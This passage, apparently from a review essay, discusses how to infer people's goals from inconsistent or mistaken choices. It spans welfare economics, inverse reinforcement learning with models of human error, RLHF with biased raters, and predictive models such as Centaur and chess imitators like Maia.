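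Thoma sees a dilemma for anyone who speaks of hidden preferences. If these preferences are real mental states, everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against their own better judgement, which is an odd description of somebody who sincerely prefers Gambles 1 and 4. If they are only what the person would prefer under ideal conditions, it is unclear why the actual person should follow them. For example, someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read, but it doesn't follow that an ignorant person shouldn't have books.

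She proposes judging choices by people's underlying desires for features such as taste, health and low cost. These desires are often too vague to determine how much of one feature is worth giving up for another. When choices conflict without any sign of confusion, she concludes that neither option is definitely better for the person. This gives Bernheim and Rangel a principled reason to make no judgement about the mug at $5.

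### Coherence without an inner agent

Another defence of purification relies on structural rationality, which requires a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences to fit together, however they arose. This defence therefore makes no claims about mental processes. A person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes were changed just enough to fit together. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is hers, but intends to have the cake. Replacing her intention to have cake with an intention to have fruit would resolve the conflict between her attitudes.

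This account needs no inner agent, but dropping her intention to stay healthy would also resolve the conflict with a single change. One version of the defence breaks the tie with the truism that good health is generally good for people. This is plausible, but the final decision then depends on somebody's view of what is good for her, as well as on her own attitudes. An economist who wants to stay neutral about what makes a life go well may not accept that.

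The dispute continues. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers the objection about inner agents along with several others. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to make such inferences and argue that theorists should state openly which values they rely on.

Truisms about welfare can settle some cases, but not many. Most people will agree that health is worth having, so we can appeal to that when a choice threatens someone's health. But Savage could have made his preferences consistent by giving up Gamble 1 instead of Gamble 4, and no truism about welfare favours one over the other. Nor can we use a truism to decide whether a student with a mug is better off keeping it or selling it for $5.

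## Experiments that infer goals from imperfect behaviour

Machine learning researchers have mostly worked in the opposite order from economists. They start with a guess about how people err, then infer which goals would lead someone who errs that way to act as the person did. The goals they infer depend heavily on this guess. Experiments can measure how accurate the guess must be, but only if the experimenter already knows the person's goals.

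### Alice puts off her paper

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, two AI researchers, illustrated this with an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper, and each day she can work or wait. Working has a utility of −1 because it is tedious, and waiting has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She can no longer earn the reward after the ninth day. Alice waits for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. An observer tries to infer R from her behaviour.

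One observer allows only for random error. If R is clearly above 1, working today is always slightly better for Alice than waiting, because she gains nothing by delaying. This observer treats each delay as a separate random slip, so it soon mistakes a repeated error for a preference, as with the student's ten late papers. By the end of the sixth day, it is very confident that Alice does not care about the paper. A helper that relied on it might stop reminding her about the deadline. When she works on the ninth day, the observer infers that her choices were mostly noise, and its estimate of R returns to about where it started.

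The other observer also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give something d days away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k at 1, tomorrow counts for half as much as today, and the day after for a third. Suppose that the work is worth −1 to Alice and the paper 2.5, that the reward arrives the day after she works, and that the penalty for delay is too small to matter. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow, as she sees it today, is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. So she waits, intending to work tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the ninth day she works, because otherwise she would get nothing. None of her behaviour is random, and she values the paper two and a half times as much as she dislikes the work.

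In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, the observer that allowed for discounting never became confident that Alice didn't care. It avoided this mistake because they had included discounting in its list of possible errors. Alice could also have behaved the same way over those nine days because she enjoyed the pressure of the last day, but neither observer's model included that possibility.

The same calculation shows how much the inferred goal depends on the error model. For any k above zero, Alice will wait for eight days and then work if R lies between 1 + k and 1 + 2k. Models with k = 1 and k = 4 can therefore both predict all her choices, but an observer who assumes k is 1 concludes that the paper is worth between 2 and 3 to her, while one who assumes k is 4 concludes that it is worth between 5 and 9.

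Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already built a more general program, described in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), that allowed for false beliefs as well as discounting. In one of their examples, a man walking through a small town to find a meal ends up at a doughnut shop, even though another branch was closer to where he started. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he would have gone to the nearer branch. But the further one is on the way to a vegetarian café, so perhaps he set out for the café and gave in when he passed the doughnuts. On that reading, his route is evidence that he prefers the café, even though he never reached it.

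The program handles false beliefs similarly. If the man walks to a noodle shop and finds it closed, he may have wanted noodles and thought it was open. The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting, predicts the route for each, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the route he took. Human volunteers who saw the same kind of evidence also explained the man's behaviour by temptation and ignorance.

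This was progress on the problem of repeated mistakes, because the program can recognise a lapse by its pattern. But the program relied on the model's assumption that the two doughnut shops were equally good. If the man preferred the further branch, his route would show no lapse.

### Learning the error model from data

Anyone who lists biases by hand will leave some out. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn the biases instead. They modelled the agent's planning with a neural network that takes a map of a small grid and a set of rewards, and predicts what the agent will do on each square. The network's structure resembles a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. But the network's adjustable numbers also let it plan badly, in ways that nobody has to specify in advance.

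Training can make the predictions match an agent's behaviour by changing either the planner or the rewards. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a machine free to change both could settle on a wrong pair that fits the behaviour perfectly. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that an agent plans the same way on many different maps, and added one of two further assumptions.

The first was that the machine knows the agent's rewards on some of the maps. It trains the planner on those maps, then keeps it fixed and adjusts only the rewards on the others. In the student's case, the machine would need a set of earlier papers that she definitely wanted to finish on time. It could learn from these that she underestimates how long papers take, then use that to interpret papers where her wishes were unknown.

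The second assumption was that the agent is close to optimal. The machine first trains the planner to imitate a perfect one, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Starting near perfection makes the machine unlikely to end up with a planner that does the reverse of what the agent wants. But it also means the method should work worst for people who make large mistakes, and they are the people who need help most.

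Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated agents, including the short-sighted agent and the two discounting agents from their grid, and agents that overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would have its usual result. They had placed the rewards on the grid themselves, so they knew the right answers. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong planner did. But this gain was much smaller than the accuracy lost by using a neural network, which only approximates planning, instead of an exact planning algorithm. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some mixture of data and existing knowledge of human biases.

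The poor results of neural networks in 2019 are weak evidence about what larger ones could do now. A better network would reduce the loss from approximate planning, but it would need the extra assumptions just as much.

### Mistakes as evidence

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) that systematic errors can help as well as hinder an observer trying to learn what someone wants. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of whatever follows. They changed one part of the equation at a time to simulate people with different errors, then measured how well an observer could infer the rewards, which the researchers had again chosen themselves.

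An observer that treated a person's systematic errors as noise could infer their goals less accurately than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But an observer that modelled a person's errors correctly could learn more if that person was irrational than if they were perfectly rational.

Errors can show how much someone values something when rational behaviour would not. A rational Alice would write her paper on the first day whether it was worth 1.5 to her or 50, so her behaviour would show only that it was worth more than the effort. If she instead puts it off until the ninth day, and her k is known to be 1, we can infer that it is worth between 2 and 3. Random errors can be informative too. A rational person who prefers tea to coffee will always pick tea, whether they like it slightly more or hate coffee. Someone who follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 1 will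 pick tea about 52% of the time if the difference in value is 0.1, and 99% of the time if it is 5.

The advantage depends on the observer knowing the error. An observer who must infer both k and R cannot place the value of Alice's paper between 2 and 3.

### How wrong the error model can be

No one will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

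An arbitrarily small error in the model can ruin the inference. Suppose a helper tries to learn what temperature a woman likes from where she sets a continuous dial. It assumes that people set the dial close to the temperature they want, and she has set it to 20.37 degrees. She actually wants 26, and behaves as the helper assumes except for a sharp peak in her choices at exactly 20.37. If the peak is narrow enough, it contains hardly any of the total probability, so the helper's model of her is almost perfect. But 20.37 is still her most likely setting, and the helper concludes that she likes a cool room. For any set of continuous observations like this, there is a possible person who makes the model fail in this way, with a squared error in the inferred goals that is more than half the largest possible.

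Real people are unlikely to be like this. The peak has to fall exactly where the observations do, and the same woman would almost never choose 20.36. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase must not make it attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding should not switch them to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

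$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ\* is the list of numbers that describes the person's true goals, and θ̃ is the list the observer infers. The policy π\* is how the person really behaves, and π̃ is how the model expects someone with those same true goals to behave. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The constant c is larger when the fit worsens more quickly with distance from the best-fitting goals. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the upper limit on the average squared error in the inferred goals.

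The condition can fail even in simple cases, such as a navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe, but many of the biases they simulated satisfied it. In their tests on small grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred rewards. They found the same with demonstrations from real people.

The right-hand side of the formula can be large even when the model predicts behaviour perfectly. Suppose that the student wants to finish on time but doesn't, and that an observer believes she makes no mistakes and loves working at night. The observer predicts her behaviour perfectly, but its model also implies that a student who wanted to finish on time would do so, which makes the right-hand side large. Calculating the right-hand side therefore requires knowing her true goals. Hong and colleagues deliberately set this difficulty aside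 by assuming that exactly one set of goals fits the data best.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly which departures from each standard behavioural model would lead an observer who relies on it to a wrong conclusion. If the observer only needs to find the best course of action, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who, in every situation, chooses the best actions more often than any others, however their remaining choices are spread. If the observer also needs to rank every possible course of action correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the world responds to the person's actions.

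Alice falls outside even the first of these limits, because working is the best action on each of the nine days but she waits on eight of them. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild errors in a behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They allowed for a much wider range of reward functions and behaviour than Hong and colleagues' condition does, which largely explains their more pessimistic conclusion.

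An observer cannot rely on predictive accuracy to reveal that its model is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that has the right goal but mispredicts the person's behaviour on two days is right on only 98. Someone choosing between the models by accuracy would keep the one with the wrong goal. Details of how the person works would often reveal the goal, but only to a model good enough to use them.

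These results partly answer Christiano's doubt that an error model is any easier to write than a complete model of behaviour. Alice's weakness takes one number to describe. Where Hong and colleagues' condition holds, an error model is useful before it is complete, and the inferred goals become more accurate as the model improves. But these researchers could say which choices were mistakes because they either tested observers on simulated people whose goals and errors they had chosen, or proved theorems that assume a true goal. The results do not resolve Christiano's other two doubts: whether there is a good standard for mistakes in real people, and whether accuracy could supply one.

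### Raters who make mistakes

Developers of language models now infer goals from imperfect behaviour on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model normally relies on the Boltzmann formula with a single fixed β, so it treats raters' mistakes as noise. Any mistake that most raters share therefore becomes part of the inferred goal.

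Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one comparison to the next. Their standard illustration is a question by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Under the new method, a separate language model judges how likely it is that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and the reward model uses

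$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where D is the judged probability of bias. In this formula θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

Suppose three of four raters choose the wrong answer about Linda. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 higher than the right one. If the judge's verdicts set β to 0.1 for the three wrong choices and 0.9 for the right one, the best-fitting scores put the right answer ahead by about 1.7, even though only one rater chose it.

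Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of cognitive bias. The true goal was to give the correct answer, which they defined as the least biased option according to a measure supplied by the questions' designers. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four, then trained a language model on these choices. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, about 2% of the time after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% of the time after training with a varying β.

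The improvement depended on how accurately the judge recognised each kind of bias. It was more than 80 percentage points for every kind that the judge recognised over 85% of the time, and no more than 1 point for the kinds where its accuracy was below 55%. The judge's verdicts also relied slightly on known answers, because the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect where the verdicts were systematically backwards and reverse them.

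The β in this method depends on which answer the person picked, unlike the β in the ordinary Boltzmann formula. The method is therefore more a rule for how much to trust people after they choose than a model of how they choose, and it relies on the judge to recognise mistakes. Horter and colleagues sensibly chose this design because a rule that distrusted everyone who faced the Linda question would also discard the choices of people who got it right.

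They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but respond that they do so only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, because probability theory provides the answer, but less so for equally well-studied cases such as the mugs, where no such theory determines which price is wrong.

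### Flaws that raters do not notice

When raters split evenly between two answers, the usual formula concludes that the answers are about equally good. But one answer may contain a serious flaw that takes effort to find, so that most raters are in effect guessing. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents both possibilities in one equation:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first answer})}{P(\text{second answer})} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

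Δ is how much better the first answer is by the standard a careful rater would apply, and β is how much attention this comparison gets. The term η covers tendencies unrelated to quality, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. An even split may mean that either Δ or β is close to zero.

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority of raters is right about each pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A 60% of the time against either B or C, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time, because C's flaw is obvious beside B and hard to see beside A. If each pair comes up equally often, the standard method ranks answers by total wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times, so the reward model ranks B first.

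More votes of the same kind would not help identify the values. Xing proves that for any values assigned to the answers and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the votes exactly. This is the no-free-lunch theorem again, with attention and default tendencies as the planner.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. If every model had a single quality score, and votes depended only on the difference between scores, one could work out how strongly people prefer model A to C from how strongly they prefer A to B and B to C. In about 15,000 votes on 32 models, preferences departed from this pattern more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). Nobody knows the true quality of the models, so this analysis could not test whether any method recovers it. Uneven attention is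 also only one possible explanation, because combining votes from many people who asked about many different things could have the same effect. The result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

A second data set did have right answers, set by the experimenters. In it, 25 people made more than 31,000 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive person was six times as sensitive to the same difference as the least sensitive. A single β for everyone would misdescribe most of them, even though the task did not involve their values.

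### What raters expect the machine to do

When raters compare short clips of a machine's behaviour, their choice may depend on what they think the machine will do afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who thinks it drives badly will prefer the inland road, though both may want to arrive quickly and safely. An observer who assumed that every rater expects perfect driving would conclude that the second rater doesn't mind a slow journey.

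To test whether such beliefs affect real raters, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared the same pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The researchers analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. In those answers, the group that had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often (p = 0.015, 46 people per group), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The experiment shows that beliefs can change ratings. It does not show that one group's ratings were closer to its goals, because the researchers did not measure what participants wanted from a car.

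To run a test where the correct answer was known, the researchers used simulated raters and a grid whose rewards they had set themselves: 200 for reaching the goal, −200 for falling off a cliff and −1 for any other step. They made the machine move at random some of the time, and varied how often the raters thought it did so. When the machine moved at random half the time, training on ratings from raters who knew this gave an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who thought it never did. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, raters who thought it never did gave the better result, with an average return of 3.11 compared with 1.47 for raters who knew the true rate. Correcting raters' beliefs is therefore not guaranteed to improve training.

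### Changing the raters to fit the model

If people do not match the error model, researchers can try to influence them to match it, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They compared two main accounts of how people judge clips of behaviour. In one, people judge a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards they see in it. In the other, people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far each decision in it fell short of the best one available. The two accounts can favour different clips. In the researchers' delivery game, each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. A clip in which the vehicle collects coins while going the wrong way can have a higher partial return, but more regret, than a clip in which it heads straight for the destination.

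The researchers taught people the rules of the game, then trained some to judge clips by regret and others by partial return. Both trained groups gave ratings that fitted the account they had learned better than an untrained group's ratings did. But only the training in regret led to better estimates of the game's rewards. Training in partial return led to comparatively poor estimates, even when the machine used partial return to interpret the ratings. A closer fit between people and the model therefore did not guarantee a better estimate of the goal.

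Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained people on the delivery game and asked them to rate clips from a different game, about a spaceship. Training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a second game was too tiring. Untrained people's ratings were also already fairly close to the regret account, which left less room for training to bring them closer.

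The true goal in these experiments was a scoring system that the researchers invented and taught to everyone. They say their training changes how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. This is easy to accept in the game, because the points stay the same whatever the raters learn. A company that trained its raters to judge medical advice in a certain way would have no scoring system to check against. If the ratings changed, the company could not tell from them whether the raters were now expressing their old views more clearly or had adopted the company's.

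### People who are still finding out what they like

All of these methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed, but people often have to discover what they enjoy. Someone new to films may watch every genre for a while before settling on thrillers, and an observer who gave those early choices full weight would underestimate how much they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

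The answer depends on how the person learns. If an observer knows only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can learn which option is best for that person and, in general, nothing more. The proof uses the example of someone who always picks the same film genre. That person may like only that genre or like all genres equally, and an observer cannot tell which, however long they watch.

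An observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann formula throughout, using estimates of their own tastes that gradually become accurate. The observer can then estimate the strength of a preference from how often the person has chosen each option. Suppose that β is 1 and that someone enjoys thrillers 1 point more than comedies, but doesn't know this for the first 100 films and chooses between them at random. After that, they pick thrillers 73% of the time. From the overall frequencies, the observer would estimate the difference at 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the limit on the observer's total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks. As in the example of tea and coffee, the observer can learn how strong the preference is only because the person still sometimes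 picks the worse option.

The theory was not tested in an experiment. It assumes that the person's true goal is a given reward function, that the observer knows β, and that people's estimates of their own tastes converge on that function. It therefore applies to someone who tries many genres and ends up knowing what they enjoy. A student who has finished every paper late for ten years also behaves consistently, so an observer relying on the theory would conclude that she had learned to like finishing late.

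## Accurate predictors of human behaviour and what they leave open

A developer who only wants to predict what people will do can train a large model on records of their choices, without a model of their errors. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce such predictors, but argued that an accurate predictor would not distinguish people's good decisions from their bad ones. His argument was hard to test in 2015 because no program predicted people well across many kinds of task, but several now do.

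### What an accuracy score rewards

Developers usually train a predictor to lower its negative log-likelihood. For a record of n choices, this is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Here aᵢ is what the person did at step i, hᵢ is all the information the model has at that point, such as the instructions and the person's earlier choices, and P is the probability the model assigned to aᵢ. A choice the model gave 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, and a choice it gave 10% adds 2.30. The formula has no term for whether an action served the person's goals, so if the model gives 90% to the student starting her paper too late, and she does, that adds the same 0.11 as a correct 90% prediction that she will eat lunch.

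A model with the right goals will not necessarily score better than one with the wrong goals. Consider Steinhardt and Evans's example of a man who works through 99 dull days for the sake of the hundredth. Suppose one model treats him as enjoying dull tasks and assigns 99% probability to the dull task every day. Its penalties over the 100 days add up to 5.6, mostly from the last day. Another model has his goal right but is less certain how he will pursue it, and assigns 90% to whatever he does each day. Its penalties add up to 10.5, so training would select the model with the wrong goal. The model with the right goal would have to assign his actions at least about 94.6% each day to score better.

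Steinhardt and Evans supported their worry with an example from language modelling. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree-like structure, yet models built around trees predicted the next word worse than models that treated a sentence as a string. The example looks less discouraging now, because large neural networks seem to learn a good deal of grammar without anyone building it in. A very good predictor may therefore come to represent a mechanism that a mediocre one can do without.

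### Hidden variables

Steinhardt had made the underlying point about any quantity that the data do not record. If the true process is among those a model allows, and the data are rich enough to single it out, then maximising accuracy also gets the hidden quantities right. If the model is misspecified, it may not. (Degenerate decompositions are a separate difficulty, because they fit perfectly and the data never single one out.)

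One of his examples is a model that predicts which drinks people buy without using the weather. Suppose a man likes iced tea 2 points better than hot tea on warm days, likes hot tea 1 point better on cold days, and chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If 70% of days are warm, he buys iced tea about 70% of the time. The model fits his purchases best if it assumes he always likes iced tea 0.83 points better. That figure gives the right yearly totals, but it doesn't match his tastes on either warm or cold days, and ten more years of data with the same weather wouldn't change it.

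As a remedy, Steinhardt proposed judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones unlike those in the training data. This exposes the error in the tea model, which still predicts that the man will buy iced tea 70% of the time in a cold month, when he buys it only 27% of the time. It can also expose an error about the dull task. If someone offers the man a shortcut on day 50, a model on which he enjoys the work predicts that he will carry on, but a man who wants the result will take the shortcut. Steinhardt admitted that it was less clear how to train a model to do well on such tests, since nobody usually observes what would have happened.

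Steinhardt and Evans used the example of a smoker called Bob to show that even a model that passes those tests perfectly might not be good enough. Bob would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. A model that assumes Bob values smoking will predict his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans still thought that an AI system helping Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. One reader disagreed, arguing that Bob does prefer to smoke and merely believes that he would prefer not to. The tea drinker's purchases in December reveal that the model left out the weather, but the two sides in the dispute about Bob can agree on everything he will ever do.

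### How well machines now predict people

Risky choice was one of the first areas where a neural network outperformed psychologists' theories. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained one on about 13,000 problems in which people chose between gambles. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also recovered the S-shaped curve of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which each further pound won or lost matters less than the one before, and showed that the value people give an outcome depends on context in ways that nobody had formalised. An economist who wanted to help these people would still have to decide whether the curve describes what money is worth to them or a distortion in how they weigh it.

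A program called Centaur extended this approach to much of experimental psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of written transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. During training, they scored the model's predictions only on the words that recorded a participant's response. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

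On those participants, Centaur's negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted behaviour better than they did when familiar experiments were changed. When a task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. When a gambling task gained a third option, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98.

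In an earlier study, participants tried to predict either what other people would do in simple economic games or what an artificial agent would do. When Centaur took the participants' place, it predicted people correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent only 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues count the lower figure as a success because it mirrors the human participants' results. A program meant to help someone predict the artificial agent would need to be more accurate than Centaur was.

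Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well, but dispute what can be concluded from this. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether a match in behaviour indicates a match in the underlying processes. Knowing the mechanism would be useful, but it might not reveal people's goals either. The program of Armstrong's button-pressing agent is fully known, yet three different accounts of the agent's goals are consistent with it.

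*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a more practical failing. In a task where the better option changes partway through, Centaur predicted the next choice about as well as a specialised model, but its behaviour differed from people's when it generated a whole run of choices by itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants work out a sorting rule that keeps changing, it stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones substantially more often than people do. To predict how the student's month would go if she started earlier, a helper would need to simulate a whole run of choices like this.

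### Successors and the noise ceiling

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. For new participants in familiar experiments, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could match a rerun of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Eight models trained in the same way scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and the rerun scored 0.524. These scores are averaged over tasks rather than responses, so they can't be compared with the 0.44 above. Oh and Gobet think the models may be close to a noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could achieve given that people are partly unpredictable.

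They also tested whether such models ignore the task and merely extrapolate from a participant's earlier choices, by replacing the details of what participants saw and the results they got with generic wording. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, so the models do use the task. But their accuracy doesn't carry over well to new kinds of experiment. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the same eight models' scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model with no training on Psych-101.

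If the models really are near the ceiling for familiar experiments, they have little accuracy left to gain there, so a developer can't count on further gains to separate goals from errors. The ceiling could instead reflect a limit of the training method, as Oh and Gobet acknowledge. Either way, mistakes can't be identified by how unpredictable behaviour is. A man who tosses a coin between two jams that he likes equally is unpredictable but makes no mistake, while the student makes the mistake of being late every time, which any decent model will predict.

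A larger comparison appears to offer a way of isolating human error. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled data from 208,021 participants and used it to test base models, which are trained only to predict text, and post-trained models, which are trained further to follow instructions, reason correctly or handle images. The further training made models worse at predicting people in almost every direct comparison. The effect was small, averaging 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models, but it grew between generations of models. For models trained to follow instructions, it rose from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may capture human heuristics and biases, which training for correct reasoning then overwrites.

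Perhaps one could treat the base model as the person, the post-trained model as the person without the mistakes, and the difference between them as the error model. This might work quite well for logic puzzles, but the difference reflects whatever the developers rewarded. It was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and in psycholinguistics it is much less clear that departing from human behaviour means improving on it. Even for the puzzles, separating out the mistakes depends on correct answers that the developers supplied, and a model could predict human choices without containing that information.

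The newest of these models predicts the choices of particular people. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) gave each of 591 participants tasks from two of four categories, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. It beat Centaur in every category. For choices involving risk or delay, it scored 0.720 using behaviour from an unrelated category of task, compared with Centaur's 0.802 (lower is better). This improvement is useful to anyone who wants to help individuals. Binz and colleagues had found that giving a model someone's age, nationality and education barely changed its predictions.

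Asano and colleagues distinguished errors from preferences only when they checked the quality of their data. In a task with two slot machines, participants' average regret fell from 1.31 on the first trial to 0.90 on the tenth, which the researchers took as a sign that people were learning. For gambles, they checked only that people differed, because they treated a taste for risk as a preference with no correct answer. The training score makes no such distinction, and improves whenever the model predicts a participant's choice, whether that is the worse slot machine or the riskier gamble. Choosing the worse machine counts as an error only because the researchers decided that the slot machine task has a right answer.

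### Chess, where the goal is known

Everyone agrees what counts as winning at chess, so it is much easier to say which moves are mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues, introduced Maia, a program trained to predict human moves rather than to win. It has versions for different skill levels, including one trained on players rated between 1100 and 1200 and another on players rated between 1900 and 2000. A version that predicts weak players well has to predict their blunders too.

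Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be used to find which of those moves are blunders. It estimates the chance of winning from any position, and a move that cuts the player's chance from 60% to 20%, for example, is a blunder. This classification depends on the rules, which define winning, and on the assumption that the player wants to win, but not on Maia's accuracy. A father who deliberately loses to cheer up his daughter may make the same moves as a beginner, and Stockfish would mark them as blunders in both cases.

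### Imitators that beat the people they copy

Chess also provides the best evidence against Christiano's remark that a perfectly accurate model leads to mimicry and no farther. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained programs to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One program was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and results, but no ratings or evaluations of positions.

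A setting called temperature controls how such a program picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts the players would, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely move. At temperatures near zero, the programs trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, well above any player whose games they had learned from. The program trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

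For example, suppose two players face positions with ten legal moves, only one of them good. One player always finds the good move in openings and moves at random in endgames. The other does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings, each player finds the good move 55% of the time. A program that matches the pair's combined move frequencies plays the good move 55% of the time in both phases and each bad move 5% of the time, so it does no better than either player. If it instead always picks the most likely move, it finds the good one every time.

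Zhang and colleagues prove that the first half of this example holds generally. If every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move, an exact copy of the group cannot on average outperform its best member. Christiano claimed something close to this. The program improves only when it departs from the accurate model, playing common moves more often than people do and rare moves less often.

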